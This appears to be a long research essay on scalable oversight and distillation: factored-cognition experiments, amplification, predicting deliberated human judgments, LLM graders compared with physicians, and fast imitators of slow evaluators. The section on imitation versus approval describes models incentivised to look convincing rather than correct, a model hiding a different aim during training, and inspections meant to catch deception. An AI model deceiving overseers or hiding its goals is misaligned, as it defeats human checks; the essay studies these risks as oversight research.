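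Ordinary reading proved much harder. In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review proposed answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge with the same limits had to work out which expert's reply was honest. By October 2019 Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. One tree of these questions grew to 195 assignments shared among 22 people and was unfinished after more than two months.

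Ought also trained the language model GPT-2 to copy how people split estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, into steps. On new questions, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, though a step that differs from the human one isn't necessarily wrong. This model was an early, weak version of an H′ trained on people. Current models are far more capable than GPT-2, so we can't infer much from this result about what they could do.

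Ought (2020) then tried a simpler test with 49 claims about film reviews. Experts who had read a review wrote an argument for a claim, and other experts added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Judges who saw only the claim judged 55% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% when they saw quotations for and against it and 69% when the argument had another layer.

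These figures are weak evidence that splitting helped. The last improvement amounts to two claims out of 49, and the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the results. With other reasonable settings, the deepest arguments gave accuracies of 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Requiring every step to pass also led them to reject 14 of the 24 true claims in the deepest arguments.

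Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers. The full review showed they were older, but the evidence was scattered, and no short quotation could convey it to a judge who saw only one step. A later section covers thinking that can't be divided or shortened this way.

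Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran a much larger test with a trained model. They cut novels into passages short enough for the language model GPT-3, which could take in about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until it had one for the whole book. People wrote example summaries at various levels and compared pairs of the model's summaries. They only needed to read the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level was a set of earlier summaries. If people had needed to read whole books, each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

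To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and had two people read each one. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

The scores also fit a pattern of errors compounding from level to level. Summaries of whole books scored well below the model's work on any single level because they contained the mistakes from all the levels beneath. Some of those mistakes arose because the model saw too little of the book. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model reported a marriage proposal because it had only the passage and not the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear.

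Training at higher levels didn't solve this, as models trained on all levels did no better than models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them. Improving the model also changed the summaries it produced for the next level, so it received inputs there that it hadn't been trained on. Wu and colleagues considered this a possible cause, along with the order in which they introduced the levels.

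Wu and colleagues never trained a model to turn a book into a summary in one step. That would have required a model that could process a whole book, and they expected it to save little computation because most of the work was at the lowest level. The experiment shows that assisted people can supervise a long task, but it did not test the final distillation.

### Imitation or approval

In the 2018 experiment, X learned by imitation, which means it was trained to reproduce the assisted system's answers. X can also learn from approval. It proposes an answer, the overseer scores that answer with help from copies of X, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model can predict the scores, so the overseer only has to score a sample of the answers. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way.

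Approval has a practical advantage because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Ought gave the example of checking a completed Sudoku in its 2019 report, and the relative ease of judging was one reason it moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up their evaluation. A score also provides a way to compare imperfect copies of a demonstration, which Ought argued a model needs when it can't copy the demonstration exactly.

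Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on summaries of short passages. With 5,000 example summaries and 5,000 comparisons, their model did about as well as one trained on 10,000 example summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 example summaries. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect, so for this task people's time was better spent on them once the model had learned the basics. But the labellers could read each passage themselves, so the test didn't measure how well approval works when the overseer can't check an answer directly.

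Occasional overseer failures also affect approval training less than imitation. If the overseer gives a wildly wrong score 1% of the time at random, an answer's average score changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A terrible answer still gets a very low average score, and a well-trained model will avoid it. But a model that imitates an overseer who gives terrible answers 1% of the time will learn to give them too.

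But training a model on approval gives it an incentive to look good. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what imitation and approval would produce if training were perfect. Imitation would produce the answer given by an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Whether that answer is good depends on the people and how they work together. With approval, the people at every layer also rely on a model trained to win an earlier overseer's approval. Such a model might produce good ideas that no person would have had, but it might also produce convincing but wrong ones. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about the whole tree.

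He mentions a compromise in which the overseer decides on an answer before seeing the model's, then scores the model by how close it came. This turns approval-based training back into imitation and removes most of the model's incentive to persuade the overseer. It is the same precaution as finishing a review before looking at the prediction. But the overseer then has to produce an answer each time, which loses the advantage of only having to judge one.

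A model trained by imitation could give the right answers in training while pursuing some other aim. In Hubinger's variant with *intermittent oversight*, H inspects each improved model, with help from an earlier version, before the developer uses it as the new assistant. They look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour by studying the model's internal workings and constructing inputs meant to make it fail. If they find a problem, the developer can fix it before the next round.

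Hubinger argues that the inspectors will always be at least as capable as the system the model learned to imitate. The model could still become more capable than that system by finding a more efficient way to do the same work. Hiding deception might also be easier than detecting it, so even a stronger inspector could fail. He therefore suggests inspecting often enough to catch deception when it first appears, or checking for a simpler property that would rule it out. One candidate is that the model aims only to match a fixed standard and ignores the effects of its answers. Verifying this would require very good tools, and Hubinger leaves open whether they will be available.

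He also notes that a person doesn't have to take part in every round of questions. The model can stand in for H part of the time, particularly when it is confident, much as H′ did in 2018.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Deep Cogito says it uses the loop to train language models. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built from existing Llama and Qwen models. In the amplification step, a model spends more computation on a problem, for example by reasoning at length, sampling several answers or verifying them. The distillation step trains the model to do as well with less computation. The improved model then starts the next round.

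In the 2018 proposal, H's way of splitting questions defined what counted as a good answer, whereas in Deep Cogito's description, extra computation amplifies the model and no person coordinates the copies. The company presents this as an advantage because the overseer's intelligence then doesn't limit the model. But somebody who wants a fast model that keeps a careful person's judgment needs to know what the model is being improved towards. Checks can settle that for code or mathematics, but Deep Cogito says it uses the method in all domains.

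Nearly four months later, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) introduced four more models, three of them larger than any in the first release. The company reported that the largest, with 671 billion parameters, matched the then-latest version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with reasoning chains 60% shorter. It also said that all eight Cogito models together cost less than $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand training experiments.

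Successful distillation should produce shorter reasoning for the same score. But Deep Cogito also trained the largest model directly on the quality of its reasoning to discourage it from wandering, which could shorten the reasoning even without repeated rounds. The company's announcements compare its models with competitors and with other versions of Llama and Qwen, which have different training data and methods. A fair test would train the same starting model on the same budget with and without the loop, and report its accuracy after each round. Without such a test, we can't tell how much the loop contributed or whether errors were building up.

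Other recent work borrows parts of the method. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write prompts for a second language model. During training, the prompt writer gets written critiques over several turns and can consult a store of earlier successes. It is meant to learn from these until it can write a good prompt in one attempt without either, which turns a slow process into a fast one. The paper leaves for later work a full study of how the finished model can be used.

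*SAGE-32B* (2026) mostly uses ordinary distillation from a stronger model, though it calls its method "Distillation and Amplification". A separate DeepSeek model, the teacher, works through 5 million tasks that involve using software tools, and the smaller model learns from the results. For each correct use of a tool, the training data includes three plausible mistakes, such as a flight date in the past. The smaller model also learns to correct its own failed attempts from the teacher's critiques. In iterated amplification, the teacher would improve along with the student, because copies of the student would help produce the next round of answers.

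## Can a model predict what people would conclude after long thought?

Random review and iterated amplification both depend on a fast model that can predict a slow judgment. In 2018, Evans and colleagues directly tested whether a model could do this. They asked people the same question three times, with more time to think each time, and then tried to predict the last answers from training data that could consist almost entirely of first answers.

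### Fermi estimates and political claims

The study used two kinds of question. Fermi questions call for a rough estimate from general knowledge, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg or whether the drive from London to Amsterdam is shorter than 371 miles. People weren't allowed to look anything up. For the other kind, people judged claims by American politicians and journalists, such as the claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package. They could search the web for these, and professional fact-checkers' verdicts counted as the correct answers.

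Each answer was a probability that the statement was true. On a Fermi question, people gave a first answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60, and then had another 180 to settle on a final one. The periods for political claims were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop sooner, and even the full time was about four minutes for a Fermi question and eight for a political claim, far less than a five-hour review.

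In total, 619 people gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions, and 594 people gave 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political claims. The typical participant answered only five questions of either kind.

The participants were volunteers who wanted to improve their probability judgments. The researchers had first tried paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort. A worker could answer 50% every time, or cheat by looking up the Fermi answers. Developers who pay for slow judgments face a similar problem, because they can't tell from a label how long somebody thought about it.

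### Hiding the slow answers

Everyone who gave a fast answer also gave a slow one, so the dataset had more slow answers than most developers could collect. Evans and colleagues therefore hid most of them from the models during training. Under "light" hiding, 10% of the slow answers remained. Under "heavy" hiding, 90% of the training examples kept only the fast answer, 7% kept the fast and medium answers, and 3% kept all three. For the Fermi questions, that left fewer than 190 slow answers.

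The models then had to predict slow answers from a separate test set. For each of these, the researchers also removed the same person's medium answer and, four times out of five, their fast answer, so a model usually had to rely on other people's answers to the same question.

The score was the squared distance between the prediction and the person's slow answer. If somebody settled on 0.9 and the model predicted 0.6, the error was 0.09. Always predicting 50% gave an average error of 0.138 on Fermi questions and 0.137 on political claims. With all the slow answers available for training, the best model brought this down to 0.098 and 0.123. Under heavy hiding, the same model scored 0.114 and 0.127. The share of the improvement that survived was

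Fermi questions: (0.138 − 0.114) / (0.138 − 0.098) = 0.024 / 0.040 = 60%

political claims: (0.137 − 0.127) / (0.137 − 0.123) = 0.010 / 0.014 = 71%

The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to sample rarely, because 3% of the slow answers preserved about 60% or 70% of the benefit. But the 70% figure could be anywhere from 64% to 79% because of rounding alone. On the Fermi questions, a standard method from film recommendation did slightly better under heavy hiding (0.112) than under light hiding (0.113), although it had fewer slow answers to learn from. Differences this small are probably noise.

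The benefit was also small to begin with, and even the best models were not accurate enough to replace a careful reviewer. Always guessing 50% had a root-mean-square error of about 37 percentage points against the slow answers. The best Fermi model's error was 31 points when trained with every slow answer and 34 when most were hidden. On political claims, the best model's errors were 35 and 36 points, respectively.

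These percentages are not the retained fraction. They show only how much a weak predictor lost when it had fewer slow labels.

### Faults in the data

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for three reasons.

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many people started near 50% and became more confident with time, while those who were confident from the start rarely changed their minds. Because a few minutes of thought changed so little, predicting the slow answers is a weak test of whether a model can predict the results of deliberation.

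The researchers had also expected people to differ in useful ways, with some better at science questions and others at sport. To check, they ranked people by accuracy on a random half of the answers, then measured those people's accuracy on the other half. The best two-thirds might all have been equally skilled. With so few answers per person, the models couldn't separate differences in skill from luck.

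The third fault matters most for oversight. The best full-data model pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend to how they changed with time. It ignored who was answering and what the question was about. On a question that nobody had answered, it would have had nothing to pool. The test didn't expose this weakness because the researchers drew the test answers at random, so the same questions appeared in training. In the schemes for overseeing AI, most decisions have no human judgment attached, fast or slow, so the predictor has only the content to go on.

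The researchers tried language models that could read the questions, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they found it hard to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. They suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast answers, or choosing a task where existing language models already did well. They also wanted tasks in which a little more work improves the answer a little, and responses that carry more information than a probability. One such task asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

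Ought, which ran the project with Evans's group, also wanted predictors that detect unfamiliar questions and handle them cautiously, for instance by referring them to a person. A model that doesn't use a question's content can't detect that the question is unfamiliar.

### What language models changed

One of the 2018 comparisons tested a simple rule that was given the correct answer to each question. If a statement was true, the rule predicted the average probability that people assign to true statements, and if it was false, the average for false ones. On political claims its error was 0.112, lower than the 0.123 of the best real model. This suggests that a system able to work out the truth for itself would have predicted people's judgments better.

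Knowing the correct answer isn't enough to predict deliberated judgment, though. A predictor also has to estimate how close people get to that answer in the time they have. A second rule, which predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence, had errors of 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on political claims. It did much worse than always guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong.

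Current language models can read new questions, and they have already learned a great deal about the world and how people reason. Developers often use them as judges without training them on slow labels for the task. Instead, experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the model checks whether an answer meets each one. The experts do much of the slow thinking when they write the rubric, before anyone grades an answer. In the 2018 design, by contrast, a model had to learn the standard from examples of finished judgments.

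### Grading attempts to replicate research

Experts can take a very long time to grade a whole research project. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the researchers and one of its original authors wrote a rubric that split the task into small pass-or-fail criteria, with 8,316 criteria across all 20 papers. In early trials, an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt.

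The automated judge grades one criterion at a time. It receives the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files from the attempt, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To measure its accuracy, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge passes a criterion that was not met or fails one that was. Random verdicts scored 0.49. The language model o3-mini scored 0.83 at about $66 per attempt, and the larger o1 scored 0.84 at $830 per attempt.

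Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert grader costs $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. The cheaper judge cost about an eighteenth as much. If grading takes tens of hours, the saving is larger. Neither price includes writing the rubric, which took several weeks per paper and which both human and model graders need.

The judge did best when comparing results with those in the paper (0.94) and worst when deciding whether code correctly implemented a method (0.72). This is roughly consistent with the idea that a quick reading is enough for matching numbers but not for tracing an argument. The models date from early 2025, so newer judges would probably score higher.

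Starace and colleagues treated the expert grades as correct and did not report how often two experts would agree on the same attempt, so it is unknown how close the judge's 0.83 comes to human performance. The judge would be nearly as good as another expert if experts agreed with each other at 0.85, but much worse if they agreed at 0.98.

### Grading medical answers

Medical studies do report how often experts agree. HealthBench is a large set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, such as whether a reply sends the user to emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether replies met such criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

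Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's reply met each criterion, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers compared nine automated graders with the settled verdicts on 997 criteria.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used real laboratory reports. Three physicians who had not helped write the criteria judged one model's answers on 1,296 points. The researchers compared the automated grader with the majority of the three, and each physician with the other two. Where those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

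| Study | Agreement between experts | Agreement of the model with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, research replications | none given | F1 of 0.83 |
| HealthBench, as described by Borgohain and Mariathas | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese consultations | F1 of 0.756 | F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 |
| Zhao and colleagues, laboratory reports | F1 of 0.904 | F1 of 0.930 |

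The models appear to beat the physicians in the two most recent studies, but the Japanese study measures the two groups against different standards. Its 0.756 figure compares one physician with the other, while the models' figures compare them with the settled verdicts. Against those verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every model.

That comparison, though, favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the settled ones. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. If the group kept those verdicts and sided with one physician or the other on the remaining 24.4%, the two would match the settled verdicts 75.6% + 12.2% = 87.8% of the time on average, no matter which physician the group sided with on each criterion. Their actual scores average 0.878. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the physicians' high scores about whether they judge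 better than the models.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this by leaving each physician out of the verdict they were scored against. The grader still scored slightly higher, although the confidence intervals overlap (0.915 to 0.945 for the grader and 0.888 to 0.919 for the physicians). Its largest lead was on whether an answer made a sound recommendation. It also led on applying evidence to the patient, where the physicians agreed least. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating its lead on the evidence criteria as an advantage, because the right verdict there was often unclear. *ClinConsensus* (2026) instead kept the labels separate by having two independent groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions.

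A model can match a combined verdict better than one physician does, even without knowing more medicine, because individual physicians' lapses partly cancel out in the combined verdict. The written criteria also make the task much easier, since deciding whether a reply mentions an ambulance takes far less thought than deciding what a good reply should contain.

Extra reasoning didn't bring the graders closer to the physicians either. In the Japanese study, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 when it answered directly and 0.820 or 0.825 when it reasoned first. It was also the best of the nine and small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so each additional verdict takes very little compute.

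Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the physicians' disagreements. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case and from chance. As in 2018, knowing who was judging would have helped a predictor very little. The text didn't help much to predict disagreement either. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a model using simple features such as length picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, and models using a numerical summary of the whole text did no better than chance.

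Longer deliberation might settle some of these disputes. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Reviewers with time to obtain the missing facts could give more consistent verdicts, which might be easier for a model to learn. But missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

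### Whose reflection should the model predict?

Wei Dai has argued that predicting what somebody would approve of after long thought requires specifying what kind of reflection counts, who does it, and what beliefs and values that person starts from. He made this point when others suggested that Christiano's approval-directed agent would be more robust than an AI system that infers people's preferences while remaining uncertain about them. He doubted that it would be, since both designs need a model of the person and of how the person should reflect.

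One reply is that the predictor can learn from the sampled reviews to reproduce the approvals that result from reflection, without a theory of reflection. If a particular reviewer spends five hours on a decision with a particular set of tools, their conclusion is by definition the deliberated judgment. Dai leaned towards Christiano's approach, though mainly because he understood it better than the alternative.

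The reply is convincing for any procedure that a developer actually runs. But the developer still has to choose the reviewers, the hours and the evidence, and those choices can change the verdict even if a grader applies the criteria perfectly. In one case from the Japanese study, a user with acute chest pain asks for help, and Claude Opus 5.5 advises calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The response scored 0.51 under criteria that the researchers had only translated, partly because those criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. It scored 0.84 under criteria that physicians had adapted to Japan. Across 18 models with three responses each, none of the 54 responses met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, and 48 met the adapted one.

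Hisada and colleagues also found mistakes in the original criteria. One criterion deducted eight points for first-aid advice that a good reply should give. Another awarded seven points for stopping a medication while a third deducted ten for the same thing, because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them. More than a third of the problems the researchers corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. When the standard is defined by examples, the predictor learns such mistakes too.

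Examples also don't settle every case, because two ways of reflecting might agree on every reviewed decision but disagree on a new kind of decision. Further random reviews would eventually reveal the difference if that kind of decision became common. No sample can define a reflection that nobody carries out, such as the unlimited reflection some proposals treat as the ideal.

For moral questions, Dai thinks a solution would take a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how philosophical questions should be answered. People would need an account of the right way to deliberate about values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. He adds that people hold moral views partly to gain status and seldom admit it. If he is right, a longer discussion among reviewers might make their answer more respectable but no more correct. Without an accepted account of how to deliberate, a developer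 can still work out which sources a research assistant should trust, but someone who wants an AI system to act on humanity's considered values has no agreed procedure to sample from.

### A model against a person in a hurry

A predictor can be imperfect and still be better than the human supervision it would replace. In his essay on the counterfactual loop, Christiano pointed out that people often make decisions quickly or under emotional pressure, while the predictor is meant to predict what they would conclude with plenty of time. He proposed recording the circumstances of a decision, then testing whether a person or an AI system better predicts the outcome of an extended deliberation about it. If the AI system predicts better, he argued, the objection to letting it decide becomes substantially weaker. One of his examples was autonomous weapons, where the person in the loop may have only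 seconds to decide.

To run the test, a developer would save the record of each decision and get two quick verdicts on it, one from the model and one from a person under the usual time pressure. Reviewers who had seen neither verdict would then deliberate at length. The developer would count how often the model and the person each matched the reviewers' verdict.

Reliable results would take a lot of review time. Suppose the model matches the reviewers 85% of the time and the hurried person 80%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the developer needs about 900 reviewed decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five hours each, that comes to 4,500 hours. The developer needs fewer decisions if the model and the person tend to make mistakes on the same ones, which is likely when some decisions are harder than others.

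The 2018 study collected much of what a small version would need, since it recorded both a hurried answer and a slower one. Its results don't include the obvious baseline of using each person's fast answer to predict their slow one, but Ought has published the data, so anyone could calculate it. The comparison would favour the fast answers, however, because people revised their own earlier answers and may have been reluctant to move far from them. A fairer test would have a different group deliberate.

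The models in the medical studies come closer to what Christiano's test requires, but the physicians were not in a hurry. Scoring a physician against colleagues also tests whether experts agree, which isn't quite the same as whether the physician would keep a quick judgment after longer thought. Christiano's test would need physicians who decide at the pace of a busy clinic and a panel that has hours for each case.

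A developer should also count the most serious mistakes separately, since a model could be more accurate than people on average and still make more of these mistakes. Zhao and colleagues divided their criteria into six groups, and the automated grader scored higher than the average physician in five of them. In the sixth, detecting critical safety errors, the physicians scored 0.930 and the grader 0.906. The grader's confidence interval runs from 0.825 to 0.970, so the gap may be due to chance.

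## How much of a slow evaluator's quality survives in a fast imitator?

A fast model can agree with a slow evaluator most of the time and still have learned nothing from it. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 sources, and a quick look would have given the same verdict as the five-hour review on 900 of them. A predictor that copies the quick verdicts agrees with the deliberated ones 90% of the time, but it gets wrong all 100 sources where the long review made a difference. The retained fraction corrects for this:

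retained fraction = (imitator − quick baseline) / (slow evaluator − quick baseline)

All three scores have to come from the same test. If the score is agreement with the deliberated verdicts, the slow evaluator gets 100% by definition and the quick baseline gets 90%. The copying predictor retains (90 − 90)/(100 − 90) = 0, and a predictor that agrees 95% of the time retains half.

A developer can also score the slow evaluator, the fast imitator and the quick baseline against an outside standard, such as the results of games or the majority verdict of a panel. The imitator can then score higher than the evaluator it learned from, which gives a retained fraction above 100%. The quick baseline should be whatever the developer would use without any slow evaluations, and the choice of baseline can change the retained fraction a good deal.

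### Chess players without search

Game results show who plays better without anyone judging the moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program in which the search is the slow evaluator and the network alone is the fast imitator.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared two chess programs of this kind with and without their search. It used Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points above another is expected to score about ten times as many points. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, was rated 2470 with search and 1777 when its network picked moves without search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, was rated 2858 and 2292. At those differences, AlphaZero's network alone would score about 2 points in 100 games against the full program, and Leela's about 4.

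Both programs lost less strength when they used a network to score the position after each legal move and played the best move. AlphaZero then reached a rating of 1992 and Leela 2418. These gaps measure how much search adds, but calculating the fraction of strength retained also requires a fast player as a baseline.

In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict a move's rating in a single pass. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest, much as Christiano's approval-directed agent would. The network averaged about 57 milliseconds per position, compared with 1.5 seconds for Stockfish.

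For the quick baseline we can use GPT-3.5, a general language model that the researchers also tested. Against other programs on the website Lichess, GPT-3.5 had a rating of 1755, the new network 2299 and Stockfish 2713. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, they solved 66.5%, 95.4% and 99.8%. The retained fractions are

playing strength: (2299 − 1755) / (2713 − 1755) = 544 / 958 = 57%

puzzles: (95.4 − 66.5) / (99.8 − 66.5) = 28.9 / 33.3 = 87%

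Stockfish's Lichess rating comes from only 30 games, but a larger tournament between the programs gives similar results. With AlphaZero's policy network as the baseline, the fractions are 56% for tournament strength and 90% for puzzles.

The two measures probably differ because a puzzle ends after a few moves, while a game takes dozens and can be lost by one blunder. A chess master who reviewed the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes. The puzzle scores also look better than they are. The network retained 87% of Stockfish's advantage but failed 4.6% of the puzzles, about twenty times Stockfish's failure rate of 0.2%.

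The same network had a rating of 2895 against human players, nearly 600 points higher than against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, where a program would play on and sometimes avoid defeat, and that programs punish mistakes more reliably. The two groups also seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Comparing the imitator's rating against humans with its teacher's rating against programs would make the imitator appear stronger than its teacher.

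### Answers without the written steps

Language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps, but the extra text takes time. *System 2 distillation*, a method from 2024, trains a model to skip the steps and still give the answer it would have reached with them. The name refers to psychologists' distinction between quick intuition (System 1) and effortful thought (System 2). The model first answers unlabelled questions with the steps written out. The researchers keep only the answers that look reliable, either because most repeated attempts agree or because the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options. They then train the same model on the questions and these answers, without the reasoning.

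The original tests used Llama 2, a language model from 2023, with four slow methods. One of them judged pairs of chatbot replies by drawing up criteria, scoring the replies on each and merging the scores. On a benchmark with eight kinds of question, weighted equally, this slow judge agreed with the reference verdicts 66.2% of the time. A model trained only on the slow judge's verdicts reached 72.2%, while a control model trained on its own quick verdicts reached 60.7%. The retained fraction is (72.2 − 60.7)/(66.2 − 60.7), or about 210%.

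The student probably beat its teacher in part because it learned only from verdicts that had passed a consistency check. On writing questions, the student even agreed with the reference more often than GPT-4 did (71% to 65%), but on questions about extracting information from a text, it agreed much less often (62% to 76%).

Distillation also worked when the slow method removed biased opinions or irrelevant details from a question before answering it, and on some small reasoning puzzles where the slow method first rephrased the question. It failed on mathematical word problems, where Llama 2 needed its written steps. Newer models may well solve problems in one pass that Llama 2 couldn't, but the difference in results between judging replies and doing multi-step arithmetic is large.

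### Fast judges trained on reasoning judges

A *reasoning judge* is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Training another model with one may require millions of verdicts, so developers have a strong motive to replace it with something faster. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trains models that generate videos of robots following instructions. Its judge takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video, and the distilled version takes about 20 milliseconds. In *VeriFine* (2026), a small judge scores reasoning about driving on every criterion in a single pass, about 300 times faster than its teacher. These speedups don't measure how many good verdicts the faster judge has lost.

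*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared teacher and student directly, using human ratings of AI-generated images. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on four qualities, such as realism and how well the image matched its prompt. The test measured how often a model ranked two images for the same prompt in the same order as the combined human scores did. The 27-billion-parameter teacher wrote about each image before scoring it. The 9-billion-parameter student gave its score as a single token, while models of the same size that wrote about the images before scoring them used about 750 tokens.

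The teacher ordered 89.56% of the pairs correctly and the student 88.64%. Jin and colleagues also trained models of both sizes on the human scores without any reasoning, and either can serve as the quick baseline:

small baseline: (88.64 − 74.59) / (89.56 − 74.59) = 94%

large baseline: (88.64 − 81.35) / (89.56 − 81.35) = 89%

The small baseline is the right comparison for a developer who can only afford to run a small model. But the teacher is larger than that baseline and allowed to reason, so the 94% combines the benefits of size and reasoning. The large baseline is the same size as the teacher, so it comes closer to isolating what reasoning and the teacher's more elaborate training added.

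The student looks somewhat worse on pairs where people saw a clear difference, with scores more than half a point apart. The teacher got 1.15% of these wrong and the student 1.99%, about 1.7 times as many. The student kept only 65% of the teacher's advantage over the large baseline on these pairs. These mistakes matter most to a user, and a developer could easily overlook them by looking only at overall accuracy, where the two models are less than a percentage point apart.

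Jin and colleagues also tried to teach a 9-billion-parameter model to reason like the teacher. The model wrote its own reasoning and was trained at each step toward the words the teacher would have chosen. It reached 83.1%, and a model that learned to reason by trial and error, guided by the human scores, reached 84.0%. The student that copied only the teacher's scores beat both by more than four points. Jin and colleagues think that a small model can't produce reasoning good enough for the teacher's corrections to help, but can learn the final scores without following the argument. In the Llama 2 experiment, students trained on the verdict alone also mostly did as well as or better than those trained to write out the evaluation too.

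The fraction of quality retained is much less useful when the slow judge is hardly better than a quick one. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that checks AI-written product tags and recommendations on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. Separate evaluators each look at one quality, such as relevance, and a final reviewer combines their findings into a verdict of superior, average or bad. In identifying superior tags, the trained version agreed with human annotators 82.48% of the time, compared with 82.10% for a judge that gave one overall verdict. For explanations of why a product was recommended, the figures were 70.06% and 68.85%. With an untrained model, the multi-step procedure reduced accuracy on explanations from 34% to 28%.

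Suppose a distilled version of the tag judge were one percentage point less accurate than its teacher. Its retained fraction would be (81.48 − 82.10)/(82.48 − 82.10), or about −160%, because the distillation lost a full point when there were only 0.38 points to retain. On a test with 1,000 cases, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 1.2 percentage points, three times the size of that 0.38-point gap. A developer in this position should first ask whether the slow judge is worth imitating.

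The Taobao team turned the multi-step judge into a fast reward model by copying the judge, replacing the part that generates text with one that outputs a single number, and training the copy to rank superior outputs above average ones and average ones above bad ones. They tested the reward model by using it to help train a model that writes explanations. People rated 40.73% of the resulting explanations as high quality when the reward model had learned from whole groups of ranked outputs, compared with 37.64% when it had learned from each output separately. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise evaluates two small reward models by the mathematical ability of the model they helped to train. Such tests show whether a reward model is useful, but they don't measure how much of the judge's accuracy it kept.

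### What determines the loss

Larger imitators keep more of the slow evaluator's quality. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the same chess evaluations. The retained fractions below are based on the tournament ratings, with AlphaZero's policy network as the fast baseline.

| Parameters | Tournament rating | Retained fraction | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 27% | 88.9% |
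| 136 million | 2259 | 52% | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2299 | 56% | 95.4% |

Making the network fifteen times as large almost doubled the retained fraction. Doubling its size after that added four percentage points. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the remaining gap.

Cai and colleagues found a similar dependence on size in language models that still write out their reasoning. They trained four models on about 105,000 worked solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On a set of hard science questions, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 32.8% to 34.3%. The largest, with 32 billion, improved from 45.5% to 62.1%, a gain about eleven times as large. The smallest model may have been unable to follow the solutions. Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the solutions by difficulty, then rewrote the easiest and hardest ones to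 suit smaller models.

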